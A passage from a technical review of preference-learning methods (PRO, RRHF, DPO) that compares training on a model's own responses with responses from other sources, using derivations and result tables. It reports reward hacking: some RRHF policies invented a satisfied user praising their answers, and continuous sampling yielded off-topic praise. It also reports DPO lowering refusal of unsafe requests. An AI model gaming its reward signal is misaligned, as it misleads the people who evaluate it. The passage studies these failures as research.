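The supervised term rewards the top response and also counteracts damage from the downward pushes, as Song and colleagues found when they removed parts of the PRO loss. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on dialogues with two human-ranked responses, then on the same dialogues with a third response from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, or from ChatGPT. Each cell below gives the score from a separate reward model, followed by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Before training, LLaMA had a reward score of 38.94 and a BLEU score of 13.13.

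| Lists | Full PRO | No supervised term | No temperature | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 55.35 / 21.54 | 53.25 / 9.85 | 55.04 / 21.41 | 46.17 / 5.14 |
| With Alpaca's response | 58.72 / 22.11 | 59.71 / 18.29 | 58.40 / 21.34 | 32.33 / 2.05 |
| With ChatGPT's response | 67.97 / 23.07 | 67.84 / 21.84 | 68.40 / 22.98 | 43.16 / 6.25 |

Removing the temperature alone changed little. Removing the supervised term alone cut BLEU by more than half on two-response lists but lowered the reward by only two points, so the reward scores barely reflected the change in the text. Removing both lowered BLEU below the untrained model's on all three datasets. Song and colleagues suggest that both parts protect responses nearly as good as the best one, the temperature by weakening the penalty on them and the supervised term by shifting weight to the top response. The chain of choices mattered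 less. With three responses per list, keeping only the first choice lowered the reward by at most 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues found similar damage with sampled solutions to school maths problems. They took 1,000 problems with eight sampled solutions each, had ChatGPT grade the solutions, and trained four LLaMA models on the rankings. The smallest model solved 20.8% of test problems after plain fine-tuning on reference solutions, but 7.5% when RRHF's ranking loss was added. However, it got better at telling correct solutions to training problems from incorrect ones, assigning the correct one the higher average log-probability 87% of the time, up from 69%.

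They argue that the lower-ranked solutions were still mostly fluent and sensible, so lowering their probability also suppressed text the model needed. To test this, they blocked the gradient through the worse response in each pair, so that the loss could only raise the better one. RRHF then reached 25.5%. PRO scored 18.7% as published, 7.2% without its temperature, and 25.8% with the gradient blocked. Scaling RRHF's ranking loss down to a tenth gave 18.8%, still below plain fine-tuning.

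In this experiment, lowering the probability of lower-ranked responses did more harm than good. Fine-tuning on good sampled solutions, without any ranking loss, reached 25.1%, almost as high as the repaired ranking losses. The result may not hold for dialogue, where removing RRHF's ranking loss lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14 in Yuan and colleagues' own test.

### The first DPO step on self-generated pairs

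For DPO, the policy's own samples have a special property: the first step on them is a reinforcement learning step. Suppose the policy writes both responses in each pair, sampling them independently, and the reference model is identical to the policy. Every pair then has the weight β/2. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the ranker prefers y to y′. Averaged over pairs and verdicts, the gradient of the loss is

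$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(2p(y \succ y') - 1\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The factor 2p − 1 is the chance that y wins minus the chance that it loses. Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both factors, so the two halves of the difference contribute equally:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(2p(y \succ y') - 1\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

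Over the policy's own samples, ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and any gain must come with an equal loss. The −1 therefore drops out. Averaging p(y ≻ y′) over the opponents y′ gives w(y), the win rate of y against the policy as it stood before the step. What remains is

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -2\beta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w(y)\big]$$

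where w stays fixed while π changes. Training moves against this gradient, so it increases the policy's expected win rate against a frozen copy of itself. This is the REINFORCE update with the win rate as the reward. A KL penalty would make no difference at this point, since its gradient is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical.

Suppose that, of the three answers about pancakes, the policy writes the useful one (A) half the time, the vague one (B) 30% of the time and the false one (C) 20% of the time, and that the ranker always prefers A to B and B to C. If a tie between identical answers counts as half a win, their win rates against the policy's own answers are 75%, 35% and 10%. The policy's average win rate is 50%, so the step raises the probability of A and lowers the probabilities of B and C. B loses probability even though it beats C, because it is compared with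 A more often than with C.

Taking the best and worst of n samples leads to the same kind of step with a different reward. If y scores higher than a share F of the policy's responses, the push on it is proportional to

$$n\big[F^{\,n-1} - (1-F)^{\,n-1}\big]$$

With two samples, this is 0.4 for a response that beats 60% of the others and 1.8 for one that beats 95%. With eight samples, the figures are 0.2 and 5.6. Using more samples concentrates the training on the extremes of the distribution.

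The equivalence ends after the first step, for two reasons. Standard DPO keeps using pairs from the original policy, so the average is no longer over the current policy's responses, and ∇ log π no longer averages to zero. The weights also stop being equal, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates, while a true policy gradient for the win rate does not.

Developers can restore the equivalence by sampling new pairs at every step and resetting the reference model to the current policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses this setup. Each step then raises the win rate against the latest copy of the policy, so the basis for comparison changes during training.

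Resampling can also change where training ends. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs an example in which one number between −4 and 4 determines the policy. DPO on fixed pairs settles on a value between 0 and 2. When each step uses new pairs sampled from the current policy, the value moves to 4, where the true reward is higher. The example doesn't prove that fresh pairs always lead to a better policy.

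### Do off-policy chosen responses give a vanishing gradient?

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives another argument for self-generated pairs. It claims that a model trained with DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen response if the reference model gives that response nearly zero probability. The paper's reasoning is that as π_ref(y_c | x) approaches zero, the ratio π/π_ref and therefore r̂(y_c) go to infinity, so the weight σ(r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c)) goes to zero.

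The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at the start of training both give any response the same probability, however small. The log-ratio is therefore zero for every response, whoever wrote it, and the weight is β/2. This contradicts the argument's assumption that the policy's probability stays fixed while the reference model's shrinks.

The remaining part of the gradient is typically larger for improbable text. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. This is 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.1% and 0.2 for one at 80%.

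The weight DPO gives a pair can vanish later, once training has made the chosen response much more probable than it was. Off-policy pairs may reach this point sooner because an improbable response has more room to rise, but by then the policy has already learned to separate the chosen response from the rejected one. A better reason to worry about off-policy pairs is what happens when DPO makes an improbable *rejected* response even less probable.

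### Why the chosen response can lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as another spelling of the same answer, but it may move to much worse ones.

DPO can make the preferred response less likely even in a minimal setting, with a single prompt and answers of a single token. When OLMo, a model with 1 billion parameters, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", also lost nearly all its probability for "Yes", but the gains went to variants such as "yes".

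The cause is the way a language model scores tokens. It represents the context as one vector and each possible next token as another, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two token vectors are similar, their difference may contain little of what they share.

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction (−1, −1). This changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

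For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's context vectors. With h for the sum of these vectors over all positions of a response, it is

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \langle h_c, h_r \rangle - \lVert h_c \rVert^2$$

The higher this score, the more probability the chosen response should lose. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each group at one of five levels of the score, displacement was more severe at each higher level. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was not a useful predictor of displacement.

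*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism called the squeezing effect. A softmax turns token scores into probabilities. When training lowers the log-probability of one token, the gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of these tokens gets the largest increase, and because the probabilities must add up to one, less probable tokens can lose probability even though their scores rose.

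The table shows the result of one such downward step, of size 1, on four tokens.

| | Most probable token | Chosen token | Another token | Improbable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 15% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| After pushing down the improbable token | 88.7% | 8.7% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| After pushing down the most probable token | 74.3% | 19.8% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

The chosen token's probability falls by 6 percentage points when the loss pushes down a token the model almost never writes, and rises by 5 when the loss pushes down the most probable token.

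The table leaves out the upward push on the chosen token. If each score could move independently, that push would cancel the squeezing wherever the chosen and rejected responses have the same preceding text. But the two responses soon diverge, and after that the pushes act on different contexts and affect each other only through the network's shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real training.

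Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of responses in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less probable. The probability moved to the model's most probable next tokens. The log-probability of the top token at each position, summed along the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Such a concentrated distribution makes repetitive text more likely.

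### Whether self-generated rejected responses help

Squeezing is worst when the policy gives the rejected response a low probability, which it usually doesn't do for its own samples. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason on-policy DPO often does better than off-policy DPO, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the explanation. They tested it indirectly by fine-tuning one model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected ones more probable, and another on only the chosen ones. During DPO, other responses lost probability more slowly in the model trained on both. Judged by ChatGPT, that model's answers beat the other's 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The responses still didn't come from the policy, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure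 the benefit of on-policy sampling.

Self-generated rejected responses can be improbable too, especially if each is the worst of many samples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives". These are rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones, but that training still pushes down with large, noisy updates.

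There is also a mathematical limit on how much log-probability self-generated chosen responses can gain. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the change in log-probability equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO must therefore make chosen responses less probable. That conclusion is too strong for self-generated pairs, because the average includes both chosen and rejected responses. On fresh samples, the chosen responses can gain on average, but only if the rejected ones lose at least as much.

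Razin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that sampling from the policy is not enough. They wanted to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, a judge marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

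Here the rejected refusals were probable, but they were also very similar to the chosen ones, so training against them shifted probability towards compliance. Pairs of responses from other models, with human labels, caused no displacement. Those pairs also differed in their labels and in how much the two responses contrasted, so the result doesn't show that other models' responses are safer in general. Training on only the 5% of self-generated pairs with the least similar responses, by a length-adjusted CHES score, also solved the problem. Adding a supervised term to the loss kept refusals from dropping, but raised them less than filtering did.

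Self-generated responses therefore weaken squeezing, because the rejected response is more probable under the policy, but they can worsen the displacement caused by similarity between the two responses, because two samples from one policy are often alike. On this account, the best pairs contain a rejected response that the policy might write and that differs clearly in content from the chosen one, such as a refusal paired with a compliant answer.

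Changing the optimiser is another option. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to downward pushes that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces squeezing by penalising that curvature during training.

Removing the downward pushes altogether could make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that the downward ones work against the improvement early in training. They have no clear effect on prompts like those in the training data, but later in training they shape behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, which may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

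## The first experiments with adding the model's own responses, 2023

In 2023, two teams at the Chinese company Alibaba, each with a university partner, tested the effect of adding a policy's own responses to a list of responses from other sources. Song and colleagues used PRO and found small gains and losses, while Yuan and colleagues used RRHF and found a clear gain. Both teams trained 7-billion-parameter models from the LLaMA family, which are weak by the standards of 2026, so the experiments are now useful mainly for showing how their designs shaped the results.

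Both teams used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each conversation ends in two responses and a person has marked the better one. Song and colleagues trained on about 161,000 such pairs, divided into one subset about harmlessness and three about helpfulness. They started from LLaMA, which had been trained only on raw text. Yuan and colleagues worked mostly with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers.

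### How PRO adds a response

Song and colleagues call their procedure self-bootstrapping. It has five steps:

1. Split the prompts, with their lists of responses, into several parts.
2. For each prompt in the current part, sample one response from the policy and add it to the list.
3. Score every response in the list with a reward model and sort the list by score.
4. Train the policy on this part with the PRO loss.
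5. Move on to the next part, using the updated policy to write the new responses.

Each list therefore gains one response from the policy, which has already trained on the earlier parts. This keeps the responses more on-policy than sampling them all before training would, and it takes less compute than sampling after every update.

A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters ranked the lists, and another with 6.9 billion scored the trained policies on held-out prompts. Using separate models makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting the ranker's mistakes. However, both reward models came from the OpenAssistant project and build on the same family of language models, so they may share some mistakes.

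Song and colleagues passed each test score through the σ function before averaging, which puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100. They also report BLEU, which measures word overlap with the response that people had chosen. Two good answers in a conversation may share few words, so small differences in BLEU are weak evidence of a difference in quality.

The table gives the reward followed by BLEU.

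| List before the addition | Without the policy's response | With the policy's response |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-ranked responses | 55.35 / 21.54 | 54.20 / 23.77 |
| The same two and one from Alpaca | 58.72 / 22.11 | 57.44 / 20.68 |
| The same two and one from ChatGPT | 67.97 / 23.07 | 68.36 / 22.96 |

The reward fell by a little over one point on the human-ranked pairs and on the lists with an Alpaca response, and rose by 0.4 points on the lists with a ChatGPT response. These changes are small: near the middle of the scale, 1.15 points is about 0.05 on the reward model's original scale, and under the Bradley–Terry model a response with a 0.05 lead wins 51% of comparisons. Song and colleagues report no repeat runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

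On the human-ranked pairs, nearly nine tenths of the overall drop in reward came from the harmlessness prompts, where the reward fell from 62.96 to 59.27. The reward on the helpfulness subsets changed by less than a point. On the lists with an Alpaca response, the reward fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points on the helpfulness subsets and stayed almost the same on harmlessness. On the lists with a ChatGPT response, the reward rose slightly on all four subsets.

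Song and colleagues suspected that self-bootstrapping works only if the underlying model is strong. They also noted that the policy and the reward model that ranked its responses were small, and they expected larger models to gain more, but left that to future work. All three runs began from the same LLaMA model, so any difference in strength must have developed during training. The policy trained with ChatGPT's responses did become stronger, scoring about ten points higher than the others. But the experiment compared only three kinds of list, so other explanations fit the results equally well, including two that concern the experiment's design.

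### The bar on first place

Song and colleagues kept the original top response in first place, even if the model's own response scored higher, to limit overfitting to the ranker. The model was therefore never trained to imitate its own responses.

They also rearranged the scores so that they still descended along the list, probably by sorting them and reassigning them in order. Suppose the reward model gives the human-chosen response 0.2, the policy's response 0.9 and the rejected response −0.5. The policy's response should come first, but the rule puts it second. After sorting, the human-chosen response has 0.9 and the policy's response 0.2. PRO weights comparisons by the gap in scores, so it now treats the policy's response as 0.7 points worse than the human-chosen one, when it was originally 0.7 points better. This error grows with the policy's original score, so the loss trains the model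 more strongly in the wrong direction when the new response is better.

This probably happened often on the human-ranked pairs, at least late in training. GPT-4 preferred a PRO-trained policy's responses to the ones people had chosen in 55% of comparisons, and preferred the chosen ones in 41%. Human raters called 56% of comparisons a tie and split the rest almost evenly. The rule should have done less harm on lists with a ChatGPT response. ChatGPT scored 68.48 on the test prompts and LLaMA began at 38.94, so the policy's response would rarely have been the best until late in training. That could explain why results improved only with those lists, even if the strength of the model played no part.

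The same rule complicates the comparison between writers. With lists of three responses, the reward was 54.20 when the policy added the third response, compared with 58.72 for Alpaca and 67.97 for ChatGPT. But Alpaca's and ChatGPT's responses could take first place, unlike the policy's. The results for the methods that Song and colleagues compared with PRO give a rough idea of how much this mattered. Each cell again gives reward, then BLEU.

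| Method | Two human-ranked responses | With Alpaca's response | With ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the top response | 48.83 / 21.80 | 57.66 / 23.70 | 63.83 / 22.45 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 48.93 / 21.19 | 57.28 / 23.82 | 58.65 / 20.99 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.00 / 24.06 | 47.15 / 23.54 | 55.58 / 23.26 |
| RRHF | 52.25 / 20.91 | 55.39 / 21.02 | 63.12 / 20.86 |
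| PRO | 55.35 / 21.54 | 58.72 / 22.11 | 67.97 / 23.07 |

Chain of Hindsight trains on good and bad responses together, with words in the prompt that mark which is which. Plain fine-tuning trains only on the top-ranked response, yet it gained 9 points when Alpaca's response could be the target and 15 points when ChatGPT's could. PRO gained 3 and 13 points from the same additions. Much of the benefit of adding another model's response may therefore have come from having a better text to imitate. LLaMA's own response could not help in this way, although its early responses would seldom have made good targets anyway.

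The baseline results are less informative about PPO and RRHF. PPO learns from the policy's own samples, but here it did no better than fine-tuning on the top response, and with ChatGPT's responses it did five points worse. PPO improved all three starting models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, so Song and colleagues' PPO run may have been weak. Song and colleagues also trained RRHF only on the lists in the table, without the four self-generated responses per prompt that Yuan and colleagues normally used. Human raters preferred PRO in 40% of comparisons with this version of RRHF and preferred RRHF in 22.5%.

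### The weight of the supervised term

Adding a response may also have changed the loss, because the weight of PRO's supervised term grows with the length of the list. If that length includes the self-generated response, going from two responses to three quadruples the weight, from 0.05 to 0.2. The policy then imitates the human-chosen response more closely, whatever the new response contains. This is an inference from the published formula, and Song and colleagues report no run that holds the weight fixed.

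The results on the human-ranked pairs fit well with the idea that adding the model's own responses acts like increasing the weight of the supervised term. Reward on harmlessness prompts fell as the supervised term got stronger, from 67.20 with no supervised term to 62.96 with the usual weight of 0.05 and 55.96 with supervised fine-tuning alone. The self-bootstrapped policy scored 59.27, about where a policy with a larger supervised weight should be. Its overall BLEU score also rose, as expected from closer imitation of the texts that BLEU uses as references.

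The supervised weight may explain the change on the human-ranked pairs, but something else must have produced the changes on the two longer lists. With Alpaca's response already in the list, more imitation of the top response should have moved BLEU towards the 23.70 that plain fine-tuning reached, but BLEU fell to 20.68. With ChatGPT's response in the list, more imitation should have lowered the reward towards 63.83, but the reward rose.

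### Longer and more varied lists

Song and colleagues also extended the human-ranked pairs to three, four and five responses, adding only responses from other models. In one series Alpaca wrote every added response, and in another ChatGPT did. Three further series used one response each from Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT, adding the weakest model's response first, the strongest model's first, or all three in random order. Curie, a GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters, scored 48.71 on the test prompts without further training, compared with 52.72 for Alpaca.

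Longer lists generally gave better results. Additional ChatGPT responses kept helping, but Alpaca responses after the first helped little. The supervised weight also affects this comparison, because the formula raises it from 0.2 for three responses to 0.45 for four and 0.8 for five. Training on longer lists therefore also puts more weight on imitating the top response.

One comparison avoids this problem by using lists of the same length. With four responses, adding one from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie was the weaker model. Song and colleagues think that varied responses, including bad ones, show the policy more kinds of behaviour to avoid. A list with one response from each of the three models also worked almost as well as one with three ChatGPT responses. If variety matters this much, a second or third sample from the policy should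 add less than the first, since samples from one model tend to be alike.

### Four samples per prompt in RRHF

Yuan and colleagues gave self-generated responses a larger role. Each prompt had six ranked responses, two from the dataset and four that the starting model wrote before training. If a self-generated response ranked first, the supervised term trained the policy to imitate it.

Their default sampling method was diverse beam search with four groups and a temperature of 0.8, but they also tried ordinary beam search and random sampling. Generating the samples took four to six hours on eight A100 processors, and training took about as long. Because the samples came from a frozen model, training needed only one model in memory, while their PPO setup needed four.

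One reward model, trained on the dataset's human judgements, both ranked the lists and scored the trained policies. Its scores are mostly negative. On average it gave −1.24 to the responses people had chosen and −1.48 to those they had rejected, so a difference of 0.24 is substantial on this scale.

To check for broken text, Yuan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. For a text y of |y| tokens, and with q for the probabilities from GPT-2, perplexity is

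$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled text has high perplexity, but dull, repetitive text can have low perplexity.

The table shows the results for Alpaca with diverse beam search. The last column gives the average reward of the best response in each training list.

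| Responses in the list | Reward | Perplexity | Best in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | −1.18 | 14.34 | – |
| Two from the dataset | −1.31 | 18.88 | −1.28 |
| Four self-generated | −1.08 | 13.66 | −1.02 |
| All six | −1.02 | 14.75 | −0.95 |
| All six, second round | −0.96 | 14.31 | −0.77 |
| All six, third round | −0.94 | 14.51 | −0.65 |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.84 | – |

Training on the dataset's responses alone made Alpaca worse by this measure, because its own responses already scored higher than most of those in the dataset. Training it on rankings of its own samples improved it, and training it on the six-response lists improved it further. For some prompts, though, the best response in the list came from the dataset.

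Three runs with all six responses scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, including the difference from PPO and the gain from the third round. The sampling method mattered about as much as a second round. A single round with random sampling at temperature 0.8 reached −0.96.

Diverse beam search may have produced too little variation among the responses to be ranked. The best of Alpaca's four samples scored only 0.19 above their average. If scores were normally distributed, the best of four would be expected to lie 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation for responses to the same prompt would be only about 0.18, compared with 0.65 across all responses and prompts. Most of the variation would then be between prompts, and ranking can't use it because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

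Human raters compared the first-round policy with three alternatives, on 100 pairs of responses each. Against the dataset's chosen responses, it won 59 times and lost 11, with 30 ties. Against PPO, it won 27 times and lost 25. The second-round policy beat the first-round one 10 times and never lost, with 90 ties. If the two rounds were equally good, all ten wins would go to the same side only about once in 500 trials, so the second round probably helped, though on few prompts. Two raters judging the same pair gave the same verdict only 58% of the time.

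The trained policy also became better at ranking other texts. When Yuan and colleagues used its average log-probability per token to pick the better response in human-labelled pairs, its choice matched the label 61.75% of the time, compared with about 45% for Alpaca before this training and 46% after PPO. The reward model used to train the policy reached 68.49%.

### Learning the best response in the list

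In the first round, the trained policy's average reward was close to the average reward of the best response in its training lists. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling. In symbols, with π for the trained policy and y₁ to yₙ for the responses in a prompt's list,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_i\, r(x,y_i)\Big]$$

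In the paper's equation, the maximum is outside the average, which would make the target the average score of the best single writer. The reported figures match the version above, which picks the best response separately for each prompt.

This is plausible because both terms of the RRHF loss favour the top response. It also explains the method's practical appeal. Sampling four responses from Alpaca before RRHF training and keeping the best gives a reward of −0.97, but takes four samples per question. A policy trained with RRHF gets close to that score with a single response, or slightly above it with random sampling.

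In later rounds the trained policy falls further behind the best response in the list. Between the first and third rounds, the best response's reward improved from −0.95 to −0.65, but the trained policy's improved only from −1.02 to −0.94. Much of this gap arises because some policies learned to cheat by continuing the conversation themselves, adding a question about whether the response had been harmless and helpful and an invented user who said yes. The reward model gave these responses higher scores. Yuan and colleagues cut the added text from the test responses before scoring them, but left it in the training samples. When they left it in the test responses too, the trained policy's reward again came close to the best in the list. Part of the rise in the last column of the table therefore reflects self-praise in the training data, and the test scores in the reward column are a better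 measure of progress between rounds.

If a policy approaches the best response in its list, the obvious way to improve it is to find better responses. Yuan and colleagues tried this by collecting five responses to each of Alpaca's training prompts: two from ChatGPT and one each from an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT scored all five for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. They then trained Alpaca on about 46,000 of these lists to make a model called Wombat, which beat the original Alpaca by 616 points to 567 on an 80-question test. Wombat also beat a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574, but lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. Only one response in each list came from Alpaca itself, so the result is limited evidence about self-generated responses in particular.

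### Sampling throughout training

Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling new responses from the policy during training, updating the copy used for sampling every 32 steps. Alpaca's reward quickly rose to 0.34, 1.58 above that of the responses people had chosen. This difference was more than six times the average gap between chosen and rejected responses. Perplexity rose to 63.78. The policy had learned to answer with strings of thanks, encouragement and offers of further help unrelated to the question.

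With stored lists, the policy can only learn to prefer responses that the starting model or another writer has already produced. Continuous sampling removes that limit, but once the policy produces a phrase that the reward model overrates, training makes the phrase more common in later samples, where it is reinforced again. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and many later papers have studied it.

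Yuan and colleagues largely fixed the problem by penalizing drift from the starting model. They subtracted a KL term with a coefficient of 0.01 from each response's reward before ranking. The policy then reached a reward of −0.86 with a perplexity of 19.76. This was the highest reward of any version that still wrote reasonable text, and better than PPO's −1.03. But the penalty requires a reference model and a coefficient to tune, which RRHF was meant to avoid. Training with continuous sampling also took about 30 hours instead of four to six.

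A smaller experiment shows that perplexity does not always reveal this kind of failure. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the ranker. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.539 out of 1. RRHF on the model's own continuations alone scored 0.799, about the same as PPO without a KL penalty, and adding the real continuations from the dataset raised this to 0.861. RRHF with continuous sampling and no KL penalty reached 0.990, because the policy recommended the "great film" in the same words whatever the review was about. Perplexity stayed at 32 in all these RRHF runs. Adding a KL penalty lowered the continuous version's score to 0.635 and PPO's to 0.626.

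### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Much of the difference comes from the starting model. Yuan and colleagues also ran RRHF on LLaMA, the model that Song and colleagues used, and on a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset's chosen responses.

| Starting model | Dataset responses only | With own samples, diverse beam | With own samples, beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.31 | −1.34 | −1.27 |
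| Alpaca, fine-tuned on the dataset | −1.31 | −1.19 | −1.14 |
| Alpaca | −1.31 | −1.02 | −1.03 |

All three models reached the same score on the dataset's responses alone. LLaMA gained almost nothing from its own samples, much as in the PRO experiment, and with diverse beam search its perplexity rose to 67.12. It gained so little because its samples hardly ever beat both responses from the dataset. Its four samples raised the average reward of the best response in the list by only 0.01 or 0.02, while Alpaca's diverse beam samples raised it by 0.33. This supports Song and colleagues' suspicion that the policy has to be strong enough, in the sense that it must sometimes write the best response in the list.

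The lists also differed in the quality of the responses already in them. In RRHF, Alpaca's samples were ranked against two responses that were on average worse than its own. In two of the three PRO settings, the policy's response was added to a list that already included one from Alpaca or ChatGPT, both of which wrote better responses than LLaMA did at the start. RRHF also sampled four responses per prompt, while PRO sampled one, so RRHF had more chances of getting a good one.

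PRO could rank the model's own response no higher than second, even when it was good. RRHF could rank it first and use it as the target of the supervised term, as best-of-n learning does. Song and colleagues had adopted PRO's rule to stop overfitting, and the self-praise invented by the model trained with RRHF suggests that the danger was real. Letting the model's response rank first might therefore have raised PRO's reward without improving its text.

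Yuan and colleagues measured success with the same reward model that had ranked their training lists, while Song and colleagues used a different one. A policy can score higher on the RRHF measure by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so some of Alpaca's gain from −1.31 to −1.02 may not reflect better responses. Human raters could have settled this by comparing a policy trained with its own responses to one trained without them, but neither team ran that comparison.

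## The model's own responses compared with those of other models and people

The 2023 experiments changed several things at once, so they did not show whether a model learns more from its own responses or from those of other models or people. Later studies controlled more of the design and found that neither source was better overall. Models that already answered well gained more from their own responses, while weak models gained more from the responses of stronger ones. For safety training, one study found that self-generated pairs were clearly better, but another result suggests the opposite.

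### When good responses are improbable

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues studied when it helps to keep sampling from the policy during training. They began with a bandit, an artificial task in which the learner picks an action and immediately receives a reward. In their task, the action is a response of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of the tokens' known rewards. The starting policy rarely produces the best tokens in one version of the task and already tends to produce them in the other.

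The researchers trained the policy on the best of its own samples and varied how many samples it drew in each fresh batch. With the same total number of samples, small, frequent batches worked better than large, infrequent ones. The difference was large when the best tokens were improbable and small otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that the policy has a 10% chance of writing a good token at each of ten positions. The best of 100 samples then typically contains four good tokens. If training on such samples raises the chance to 40%, the best of the next 100 typically contains eight. A fixed set of samples from the starting policy would contain hardly any responses with more than five.

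Tajwar and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples by the direction of the KL divergence. The usual goal, reward minus a penalty for drifting, can be rewritten in terms of the best policy π*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Maximising the left side therefore means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from π* minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the target's responses. Both reach zero at the same policy, but they take different routes. If p is a response's current probability and q its target probability, one small step changes its score in proportion to

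$$q-p \quad\text{for } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi), \qquad p\left[\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]\quad\text{for } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The table applies these formulas to three responses, of which A and B are equally good.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Target probability | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Push when averaging over the target's responses | +0.25 | +0.40 | −0.65 |
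| Push when averaging over the policy's responses | +0.41 | +0.17 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on the target's responses raises the probability of B most, the good response that the policy rarely writes, whereas training on the policy's own responses most raises the probability of A, the good response that it already writes fairly often. The second effect is called mode-seeking, because the policy concentrates on one peak, or mode, of the target instead of covering them all. The policy learns to give a good response sooner, but its responses are somewhat less varied.

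Losses that lower the probability of rejected responses, such as DPO, are also mode-seeking, even on stored data, because of the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland describe as a hazard.

Because of the factor p in the second formula, a response that the policy never writes also receives no push. Fresh sampling worked on improbable targets in the bandit because half-right responses earned partial rewards, which led the policy towards the peak. A task that rewards only a complete solution has no partial rewards to guide the policy in this way.

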